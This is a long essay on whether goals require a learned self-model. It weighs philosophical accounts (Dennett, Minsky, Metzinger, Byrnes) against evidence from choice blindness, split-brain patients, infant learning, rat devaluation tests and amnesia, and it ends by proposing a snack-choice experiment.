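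| Claim | Premises it needs | What it implies about a rat without a self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Saying "I want" requires a concept of oneself | It can pursue food but can't report doing so |
| Control | Outcomes outside the self-model can't guide action, and the self-model has effects | It may represent food, but that can't guide what it does |
| Exclusive | An outcome isn't a goal unless the learner ascribes it to itself | Nothing it does counts as pursuing a goal |

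The reporting claim doesn't depend on how learning rules work, and it is compatible with the brain having any number of unreported goals. The control claim is about causes, so evidence can count against it, and the devaluation experiments do, unless rats have self-models.

The claim that only a learned self has goals can be either a definition or a claim about brains. If "goal" means something that a self ascribes to itself, no experiment could refute the claim, but it also wouldn't explain how a rat finds food. If it is a claim about brains, its defenders must show that represented outcomes don't control action anywhere outside a self-model. The claim also leaves open whether goals affect behaviour. If goals exist only in the self-model, and the self-model only describes behaviour, then goals never cause anyone to act.

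### Where Dennett, Minsky and others place goals

Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting behaviour. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett held that anything we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, and he applied the method to chess computers as well as people.

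The intentional stance ties goals to interpretation, as the argument does, but it lets anyone be the interpreter. Dennett gave the example of a hermit crab in *Consciousness Explained*, in a passage quoted in Wotton's *The Philosopher and the Beetle* (2024). The crab's design ensures that it acquires a shell, although the crab doesn't represent itself as having one. An observer can still predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants a shell. The intentional stance therefore conflicts with the claim that only a learned self has goals.

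Dennett gave a separate account of the self, as a centre of narrative gravity. Physicists use an object's centre of gravity to predict when it will tip over, even though the centre is only a point and may lie in empty space. Dennett saw the self as a similar point, around which a person's life story is organised. In another passage that Minsky quotes, Dennett compares people to novelists who try to make everything they do fit one good story, with the self as the main fictional character. But even if the self is a fiction, the person's desires need not be, because an observer can find them in the person's behaviour without hearing the story.

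Minsky thinks the idea of a single self attracts people mostly because it is useful. It lets a society hold one person responsible for a deed, and it saves people from puzzling over how their minds work. When people don't know what led to a thought, they name the self as its cause, much as they use "it" in "it started to rain". This supports the reporting claim, but Minsky places goals throughout the mind, which he describes as an assembly of parts whose goals can conflict. Urgent instinctive goals can override a person's plans, and he thinks humans would die out if they could simply ignore hunger or pain.

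He also doubts that people have one compact self-model. His character Joan sees herself as sociable among friends but anxious among strangers, and she switches between these models because each works better in its own setting. A single model that covered every setting would be too complicated to use. If he is right, the third step of the argument should refer to several agents, and the "I" in "I want" may be a different agent at work than at home.

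In predictive-processing theories, the brain tries to reduce the errors in its predictions. *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* (Venter, 2018) summarises a version by Jakob Hohwy and John Michael, in which the self is a set of hidden causes that the brain infers from its own input. Those causes include the body, character traits, desires and intentions. This account fits the second step well, but not the conclusion. If desires are among the causes the brain infers, they exist before it infers them, and the self-model can get them wrong.

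Venter objects that the brain doesn't infer everything about the self. Someone who feels their hand grasp a mug from the inside can't mistake the grasp for another person's, though they might if they only saw it in a mirror. This objection is about whom a state belongs to, so a person could still be certain that a desire was theirs and misjudge what it was for.

Byrnes comes closest to the argument, since he gives a detailed account of how a predictive brain could learn a self that seems to do the wanting. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, he analyses the statement "I want to be inside". Thoughts of oneself being inside tend to have positive valence, meaning roughly that they are motivating. The valence comes from innate drives and learned habits of thought, and it leads the person to plan a way in and go in. The Active Self is only how the person perceives this pattern. He argues that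 it doesn't correspond to anything real if it is understood as an uncaused source of decisions.

Byrnes still thinks the brain has goals, though he prefers to call them desires. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he treats desires as actual parts of the brain's algorithm and rejects the idea that people merely act as if they had them. He prefers "desire" because "goal" suggests something consistent and concerned with the future, whereas a person can want both to get up early and to stay in bed. He thinks it is a mistake to believe that these desires originate in the Active Self.

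### Whether the self-model has effects

In *The Problem of Mental Action*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger says that representing oneself as acting requires a model of whoever is in control, a model of the state to be reached, and a relation that directs the first towards the second. Someone looking for a lemon on a table expects that there is a lemon, that it will soon be easier to see, and that they will be the one who sees it. In Metzinger's theory, no self exists apart from such models. *Feeling of Being Alive* (2012) quotes him as saying that there is "no indivisible entity, that is us".

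Metzinger also says that all representations of goals are misrepresentations, because nothing in the physical world is valuable in itself. Food, for example, is good only for some organism in some condition. On his account, the brain starts by representing a state as good for the organism. When this representation enters the deeper layers of the self-model, the state comes to seem valuable in every context. Metzinger calls this hallucinating a goal. Natural selection can favour the hallucination because it gets the organism to act.

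This is the closest any of these authors comes to the control claim, but Metzinger allows for purposeful behaviour without a conscious representation of a goal, so an animal doesn't need the self-model for everything it does to reach some end. His charge of misrepresentation also applies only to value that holds in every context. A rat that treats food as good when it is hungry, and stops once the food has made it ill, isn't making that mistake.

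He is more cautious about mental actions, such as doing a sum or keeping one's attention on an object. People doing these things usually have a conscious model of themselves as someone who is finding something out. Metzinger describes three possibilities:

- The model is a by-product and has no effects.
- The model is what makes mental control possible.
- Most mental actions begin without the model, as spontaneous thoughts compete with one another, and the model appears only at the end. It might still help a person stop what they are doing.

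Metzinger says that current evidence can't decide between these. He suggests a test that would block a person's introspective access to the model, and predicts that their mind would start to wander. He also sketches how someone who denied mental action altogether could explain the feeling of it. On this account, a person is surprised to find themselves suddenly in control, and afterwards explains the surprise by supposing that an agent started it, an idea they learned from their culture.

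According to Byrnes, the self-model affects motivation only through associations between thoughts. Someone might like the idea of driving to the beach until it reminds them of traffic, and then stay home. Thoughts about oneself can change a decision in the same way. *The Active Self* adds that when such thoughts are motivating, they allow a more powerful kind of planning, because people can also plan how to direct their own attention.

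Byrnes gives the example of someone trying to give up smoking who thinks of a cigarette at the bottom of a bag, takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts everything back. In his account, the smoker found the thought of the cigarette appealing and never had the unpleasant thought of themselves getting it. If he is right, an outcome can guide a plan with several steps while the self-model contributes little, contrary to the control claim. But the example is imagined, and a real smoker might have had the unpleasant thought and then forgotten it. Byrnes also cites people who report that, after long practice of meditation, they no longer have any sense of making decisions. Many of them still write books or pursue tenure. This is better evidence, though it relies on self-report and doesn't show that they have lost every kind of self-model.

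Minsky gives self-models a larger part in choosing goals. In his account, people admire heroes and try to acquire their traits. They also make themselves predictable, so that they and their friends can depend on them, and they threaten themselves with shame if they give up. In such cases people try to live up to a description of themselves, which would make the self-model a source of some goals. But the threat of shame works only if shame already matters to the person.

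### Goals below the self

One objection is that the brain has goals whether or not it models a self. The hypothalamus helps keep the body's temperature and salt near their set points, and an animal doesn't need a self-model to be hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the innate circuits that steer learning as a "teacher inside the same brain".

A defender can reply that a thermostat also has a set point, but keeping a quantity steady is different from representing an outcome and choosing an action to bring it about. A teaching signal isn't necessarily a goal either. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* points out that a learner that plans ahead generally isn't trying to maximise its reward signal. A child who enjoys sweets comes to want sweets, because the idea of sweets predicted the reward. If the child later learns that sweets cause certain signals in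 the brain, the child doesn't automatically start to want those signals.

This reply works for a set point or a reward signal by itself, but hunger also affects plans. In Byrnes's account, when an animal is hungry, innate circuits increase the appeal of plans that lead to food. The animal's choice depends on both the predicted outcome and its present value, so the action is goal-directed, and it doesn't require a model of a self with a history.

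The defender could still say that an animal planning to eat must represent itself as the one who will eat. An argument in Wotton's master's thesis would support this reply. Wotton starts from the philosopher John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with a torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. Perry had been thinking about himself, but he had no reason to check his own cart until he thought of the shopper as "I".

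Wotton's account of this second way of thinking centers on its role in action. It uses information that an animal normally gets only about itself, such as how far the food is from its mouth, to guide actions that normally affect only that animal, such as eating. He argues that if a standard predictive-processing theory of attention is correct, any predictive-processing agent that can attend to something, perhaps even a beetle, can also represent itself explicitly. He considers this surprising enough that some readers may prefer to reject the theory.

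If beetles do represent themselves, the control claim could be true of them and of rats, but it would be much less interesting. The explanation of "I want coffee" depended on a model of one being with a history and aims, which is far richer than a beetle's information about where its mouth is.

### Ascribing goals without having any

Another objection is that agents ascribe goals for a purpose. If the brain models itself as an agent in order to predict its own behaviour, it seems to have had that goal before it had a self.

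A defender of this claim can answer that a model can form without anything aiming to form it. A neuron that follows Oja's rule comes to detect a pattern without representing that as a goal, and a self-model could arise in a similar way. This answer avoids a regress, but the defender has to admit that the process has a learning objective, such as reducing prediction error, and that in this sense the brain has a goal apart from the learned self.

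Speaking is harder to explain in this way. Suppose someone tells a waiter "I want coffee" and repeats it more loudly when the waiter doesn't hear. The sentence describes a self, but saying it is also an action that the speaker adjusts to get a result. If the self-model also supplied the result the speaker wants, as the defender may say, then it does more than describe the speaker.

### Predictions that work as goals

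If the self-model includes the prediction "I will soon have coffee" and the brain acts to make it true, as in active inference, the prediction works as a goal. *On goal models* (Ngo, 2026) says that predictive processing treats beliefs and goals as the same kind of model, except that beliefs mainly predict observations and goals mainly "predict" actions.

Not every prediction about oneself is a goal. A student who knows their own habits may expect to end up at the cafeteria without wanting to eat there. We can tell a forecast from a goal by how the student responds to an obstacle. If the path to the cafeteria is closed and the student looks for another way in, the prediction was working as a goal, but if they simply expect to eat elsewhere, it was a forecast.

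The brain learns its self-model and stores it in its connections, much as it stores the layout of a maze, so any predictions in the self-model that work as goals are goals in the brain. A defender of the claim can still say that learning rules have no goals, or that no other part of the brain has them, but not that the brain has none. To show that only the self-model has goals, researchers would need to find that outcomes stop guiding behaviour when the self-model is missing or impaired, even though the animal or person can still perceive, move and remember what leads to what.

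## Evidence on whether goals need a self

Experimenters cannot remove a person's self-model and leave the rest of the brain intact, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from people's accounts of their own choices. If people learn their aims partly by observing themselves, they should sometimes be confidently wrong about what they wanted.

### Explaining a choice

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Each person pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the cards face down, slid the chosen one across the table and, on some trials, asked why the person had chosen it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

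People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They detected no more than 26% by any measure, including interviews afterwards. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Some people justified their choice by a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn one. Raters found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for unswapped ones. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness, and say that on a radical reading people may routinely invent their reasons. But people could answer by describing what they liked about the face in their hand whether or not it had been swapped, which gives a false reason after a swap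 but may give a true one otherwise.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* also found a low rate of detection in a similar experiment, in which people in Singapore used a computer instead of cards and noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. It is less clear that people who reported nothing were blind to the swap. Johansson told the BPS Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews had ruled out the possibility that they noticed but were afraid to say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Their 41 participants chose between photographs on a computer, which swapped 8 of 30 choices and displayed each result for five seconds while a camera measured the participants' pupils.

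People reported 56% of these swaps immediately. After the researchers told them about the swaps and asked which photographs were affected, the total identified, either immediately or afterwards, rose to 92%. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned. Ten people said nothing about the swaps during the experiment, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Only 10 of the 41 people mentioned the first swap at the time, but 31 identified it afterwards.

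Someone who knows about the swaps can also look at a photograph and work out that they would not have picked it, so later identification doesn't prove that they noticed at the time. The pupil measurements are partial evidence that they did, although a pupil can widen before a person knows what is wrong. When Grassi and colleagues tested 23 other people with faces, the evidence for silent noticing was weaker. People reported 60% of the swaps immediately but later identified only 29% of the rest. Choice blindness is probably real for some choices between faces, but counting the swaps people don't report is a poor way to measure how common it is.

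Both interpretations are consistent with people having an aim when they chose. They were trying to pick the more attractive face, and would presumably have pointed to the other one if the experimenter had asked for the less attractive face. If Grassi and colleagues are right, many people knew what they had chosen and went along with the experimenter, whereas if Johansson and colleagues are right, people lost track of which face they had picked.

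Some results suggest that people use their own behaviour to work out what they want. In Singapore, people came to prefer the faces they had been led to believe they chose, though the change lasted minutes, not days. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through an incorrect movement. In both cases, a mistaken belief about a choice changed later preferences, so a self-description can influence what someone wants, as Minsky proposed in part. These results don't show that wanting requires a self-description.

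### Reasons supplied by half a brain

Split-brain patients are a more extreme case. Surgeons cut their corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a test in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. Asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which gave this answer, had not seen the snow. *A little history goes a long way* describes another test, in which experimenters showed the words "stand up" to a patient's right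 hemisphere. He stood, then explained that he had needed to stretch.

The stated aim was false in each case, but the action did have an aim. The left hand picked the shovel because it matched the snow, as the task required. This counts against the idea that an aim can guide action only if it belongs to the self that talks. A defender of that idea can reply that the right hemisphere has its own self, and *A little history goes a long way* reports evidence that an isolated right hemisphere can be aware of itself and have a view of the future. The patient would then have two selves, each with goals.

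Results from later patients, especially J.W., supported the idea of two mental systems, but few people have had the operation. Epilepsy may have reorganised some of their brains beforehand, so it is still uncertain whether all of them have two separate streams of awareness. It is also unclear how far the result applies to other people. *Reason and less* argues that split-brain explanations may differ from ordinary mistaken reasons more than they resemble them. Someone who hires the better-looking of two equally qualified candidates and mentions only qualifications did evaluate those qualifications, whereas the patient's speaking hemisphere played no part in choosing the shovel.

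### What people know about their reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson studied ordinary mistakes of this kind in their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their behaviour, so they supply a plausible cause from general beliefs about why people act.

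The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group's choices, but it can't show that any one person's reason was false. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue this research. Secretly swapping the option a person chose can sometimes show that their explanation is false.

Nisbett and Wilson's thesis was more about causes than aims. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that they accepted that people know their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans" better than observers do. A shopper may be wrong about why she preferred the stockings on the right but still know that she wanted stockings.

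Even reports about causes can be fairly accurate. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* asked people how they chose between options such as homes to rent. They described their own process more accurately than observers did, which conflicts with the view that people know no more about their reasons than an outsider could infer. But observers were also quite accurate, and the choosers might have relied on memories of earlier choices. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests that people may miss some of their mental processes because they don't attend to them, and that training could help. If so, some false reports come from inattention rather than a lack of access.

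False reports support the claim that the brain has no goals only if the behaviour they describe also lacks goals. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines such a case, a robot that fires at any blue area in its camera image. A side module with human-level intelligence can learn about the robot only by watching what it does, so it might conclude that the robot wants to rid the world of blue. A devaluation test would expose the mistake, because the robot would keep firing even if blue objects became worth keeping. None of the experiments on reported reasons included such a test, so they show that people can misdescribe their goals but not that people lack goals as the robot does.

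### Infants before they recognise themselves

If goals depend on a learned self, infants should not pursue outcomes until they have learned that self. Experimenters have tested infants by tying a ribbon from one limb to a mobile above the crib. *Infant Exploratory Learning* reports that infants as young as 2 to 3 months change how they kick when kicking moves the mobile.

Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, describe how this control becomes more precise. When experimenters tied the ribbon to one arm, 2-month-olds moved all four limbs more. At 3 months, infants moved both arms more, and at 4 months only the connected arm.

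Extra kicking doesn't prove that an infant knows it is moving the mobile. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* notes that an artificial learner with no model of cause and effect can produce the same increase. Researchers therefore also disconnect the ribbon. A burst of kicking followed by a decline suggests that the infant expected the mobile to move. According to *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, disconnecting the mobile also evokes a brain response in 3-month-olds that suggests a broken expectation. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, argue that infants can discover their control abruptly, which reinforcement doesn't explain well. However, Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the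 Mobile Paradigm*, say that the mobile test seems less reliable in laboratories than in homes.

*Infants in Control* (Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) provides other evidence of control by the second half of the first year. In the study, 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months could uncover hidden pictures by moving their gaze over a screen. The paper concludes that infants can flexibly control their eye movements.

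Infants also seem to read other people's actions as aimed at something. In 1998, Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two objects until they lost interest. She then switched the objects' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place as before, where the other object now was, than when it reached for the original object in its new place. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes this as evidence that they had encoded the reach as directed at a particular object. Infants show this pattern at 6 months, and at 3 months if they have first practised picking up toys with sticky mittens.

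Longer looking may only mean that the infants had learned which object went with the hand. *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* also found that looking times and first looks gave different results at 9 months. Infants looked longer when a moving figure changed its target, but they had first looked to where the old target used to be. They may have noticed the change afterwards without having predicted what the figure would do.

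Signs of a self-concept come later. In the mirror test, an adult secretly marks a child's face and then lets the child look in a mirror. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* reports that children begin to touch the mark between 18 and 24 months. *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* reports that infants show a memory advantage for other people's objects before they show one for their own. This order fits Byrnes's proposal that children learn the concept of wanting from others and later apply it to themselves. The sticky mittens result complicates his account, because infants' own actions helped them interpret other people's actions.

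Kicking at a mobile may not be goal-directed in the strict sense. If it were, the order would count strongly against the control claim, which says that an outcome guides action only through a self-model. *Goal directedness and decision making in infants* (Kenward, Folke et al., 2009) distinguishes movement towards a physical target, which even newborns can make, from choosing an action because of the value of its outcome. In the experiment, children learned to press a button to get an object from a box, and the researchers then made the object more valuable. When the object disappeared, 24-month-olds pressed more than children for whom its value had not changed. At 14 and 19 months, the change in value made no difference.

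| Age | What children do |
|---|---|
| 2–3 months | Change their kicking to move a mobile |
| 4 months | Move mainly the arm connected to the mobile |
| 6 months | Look longer when a hand reaches for a different object |
| 18–24 months | Touch a mark on their own face after seeing it in a mirror |
| 24 months | Press a button more once its outcome has gained value |

Children therefore pass a strict test of goal-directed action at about the age when they recognise themselves, as the control claim predicts. But memory, language and much else also develop in the second year. Kenward and colleagues suggest that the younger children may not have learned exactly what the button did, may not have come to want the object more, or may have failed to combine the two facts. Testing the same children on both tasks every month would show whether one ability reliably appears before the other, but not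 whether it causes the other.

The mirror test is also an uncertain measure of a self-concept. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in rural Kenya in which only 2 of 82 children passed. Few people would conclude that the other 80 lacked goals, or even a self-concept. They may have had little experience with mirrors or not thought the mark worth touching.

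### Outcomes without a life story

Rats provide better evidence than toddlers that goal-seeking doesn't require a sense of self. They pass the devaluation test after moderate training, and there is little reason to think that a rat models itself as one being with a history and aims.

Animals without a cortex provide weaker evidence, though researchers sometimes cite them. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by David Oakley in which rats that had lost 98.8% of their neocortex learned to run for food in as many trials as intact rats. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* adds that such rats feed, groom, swim and fight, though often at the wrong time or place. Stored values or innate responses could produce all of this behavior without the rats representing an outcome. Damage to the prelimbic cortex alone makes rats ignore devaluation, so a rat with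 almost no cortex would probably fail a devaluation test.

The same gap affects observations of children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cerebral hemispheres. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who spent a week with five families of such children and found the children awake and responsive to their surroundings. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* says his conclusions about feeling without a cortex go too far. Whatever the children feel, responding to their surroundings doesn't show that they choose actions for their outcomes.

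Memory loss is a better test of whether goals depend on a life story. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* cites work by Donna Kwan and colleagues on people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus. These patients could not imagine detailed future events, yet made relatively normal choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Prompting healthy people to imagine spending the later reward made them more willing to wait, but the same prompt didn't affect people with amnesia. People can weigh a future reward without picturing themselves in the future, although picturing it can change their choice.

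Amnesia does impair other choices. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, people with hippocampal damage failed to learn which decks paid best in a gambling task, even without a delay between cards. They may have wanted to win but been unable to learn how.

Evidence from eating is harder to interpret. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., lost almost all ability to form new memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* reports that he rated his hunger at around 50 on a 100-point scale both before and after meals. *Interactions between metabolic, reward and cognitive processes in appetite control* describes other people with amnesia who ate several meals in quick succession. These people ate without remembering their last meal, but a rat that kept working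 for food when full would fail a devaluation test. Remembering a meal normally helps make more food less appealing, so without that memory, the food may keep its value. H.M.'s operation also damaged his amygdala, which helps link food to its current value.

Losing one's memory does not remove the self either. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* studied a patient called R, who had severe amnesia and damage to several cortical areas that researchers had thought necessary for self-awareness. In one test, an experimenter secretly put eye shadow on his nose and brought him to a mirror 15 minutes later, when he would not remember the contact. The study concluded that his self-awareness had survived. The fact that people with amnesia have goals is therefore evidence against the theory that goals require a remembered past, but not against the theory that they require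 only a present sense of self.

### Whether a bodily self is enough

A defender of the view that goals need a self could reduce the self to the ability to distinguish one's own movements from outside events, which rats and infants plausibly have. The brain can do this by using a copy of its command to the muscles to predict the resulting sensation. An infant might need such a copy to discover that it moves the mobile, and a rat might need one to reach a lever.

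As with Wotton's beetle, this would reconcile the control claim with most of the evidence above but make it nearly trivial, because almost any animal that moves would qualify. It also doesn't explain why the food matters, because a copy of a motor command indicates the animal's movement, not the value of the result.

*The Affective Core of the Self* describes a richer minimal self, based on structures deep in the brain that handle bodily states and emotion. This self could supply value as well as a body. But these structures are nearly mature at birth, so the self they give an animal would be largely inherited, whereas the original argument was that the brain learns a self from regularities in its own behaviour. The paper also reports that damage to these structures causes coma and ends all intentional life. This shows that they are necessary for being awake, which everything else depends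 on, but not that goals require a self in particular.

The claim that goals need a bodily self would be more than trivial if losing only its bodily self-model made a rat insensitive to the value of food. No experiment described here has shown this.

### Testing the three versions

The reporting claim, that people can report their goals only through a self-model, fits the evidence best. Choice blindness and the explanations split-brain patients give show that a person's report may not match the process that guided the action. They don't show that all reports are inferences, and people's advantage over observers suggests they have some private information.

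The evidence from rats counts against the control claim if that claim requires a rich self. The evidence from toddlers is compatible with the claim, but the ages match only roughly. The short-lived shifts in preference after swapped choices give some support to a weaker claim, that describing oneself as wanting something can change what one wants.

The claim that goals exist only in a self-model faces the same problem with rats if it is a claim about brains, but none of these results affect it if it is a definition.

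An experiment could separate the versions by making what people say they want differ from what they currently value. It could use the task in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, in which people use a joystick to tilt a pictured vending machine left for one snack or right for another. Suppose left brings raisins and right brings crackers, and people like both equally.

1. Participants learn both actions until they use them equally often and can say which snack each one brings.
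2. They eat raisins until they want them somewhat less than crackers.
3. They rate how much they want each snack. The computer shows half of them their true ratings and the other half swapped ratings, then asks everyone to explain them.
4. They operate the machine for a few minutes without receiving any snacks, knowing that they will later have to eat what they earn.
5. They choose freely between raisins and crackers.

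The important participants are those who accept the swapped ratings and explain why they want raisins more.

| Version | What they say they want | What they do with the joystick |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting claim, with goals outside the self-model | Raisins | Tilt right more, for crackers |
| Control claim | Raisins | Tilt left more, for raisins |
| Exclusive claim, if the self-model only describes behaviour | Raisins | Tilt both ways equally, as they learned to |

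Participants who saw their true ratings should tilt right on either of the first two versions. If they don't, either the raisins have not lost enough value or the tilting has become a habit, and in both cases the test is uninformative.

Some participants would notice the swap and say nothing, so the researchers would need to measure pupils and later pay participants to identify false ratings. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported swaps more often when they were confident in their choice, so the difference in value would have to be small, and the experiment would need many participants. The last step matters because false ratings might change the preference itself. If people tilted left and then ate more raisins, describing themselves as wanting raisins would have helped create that goal. Other goals could still arise without such a description.
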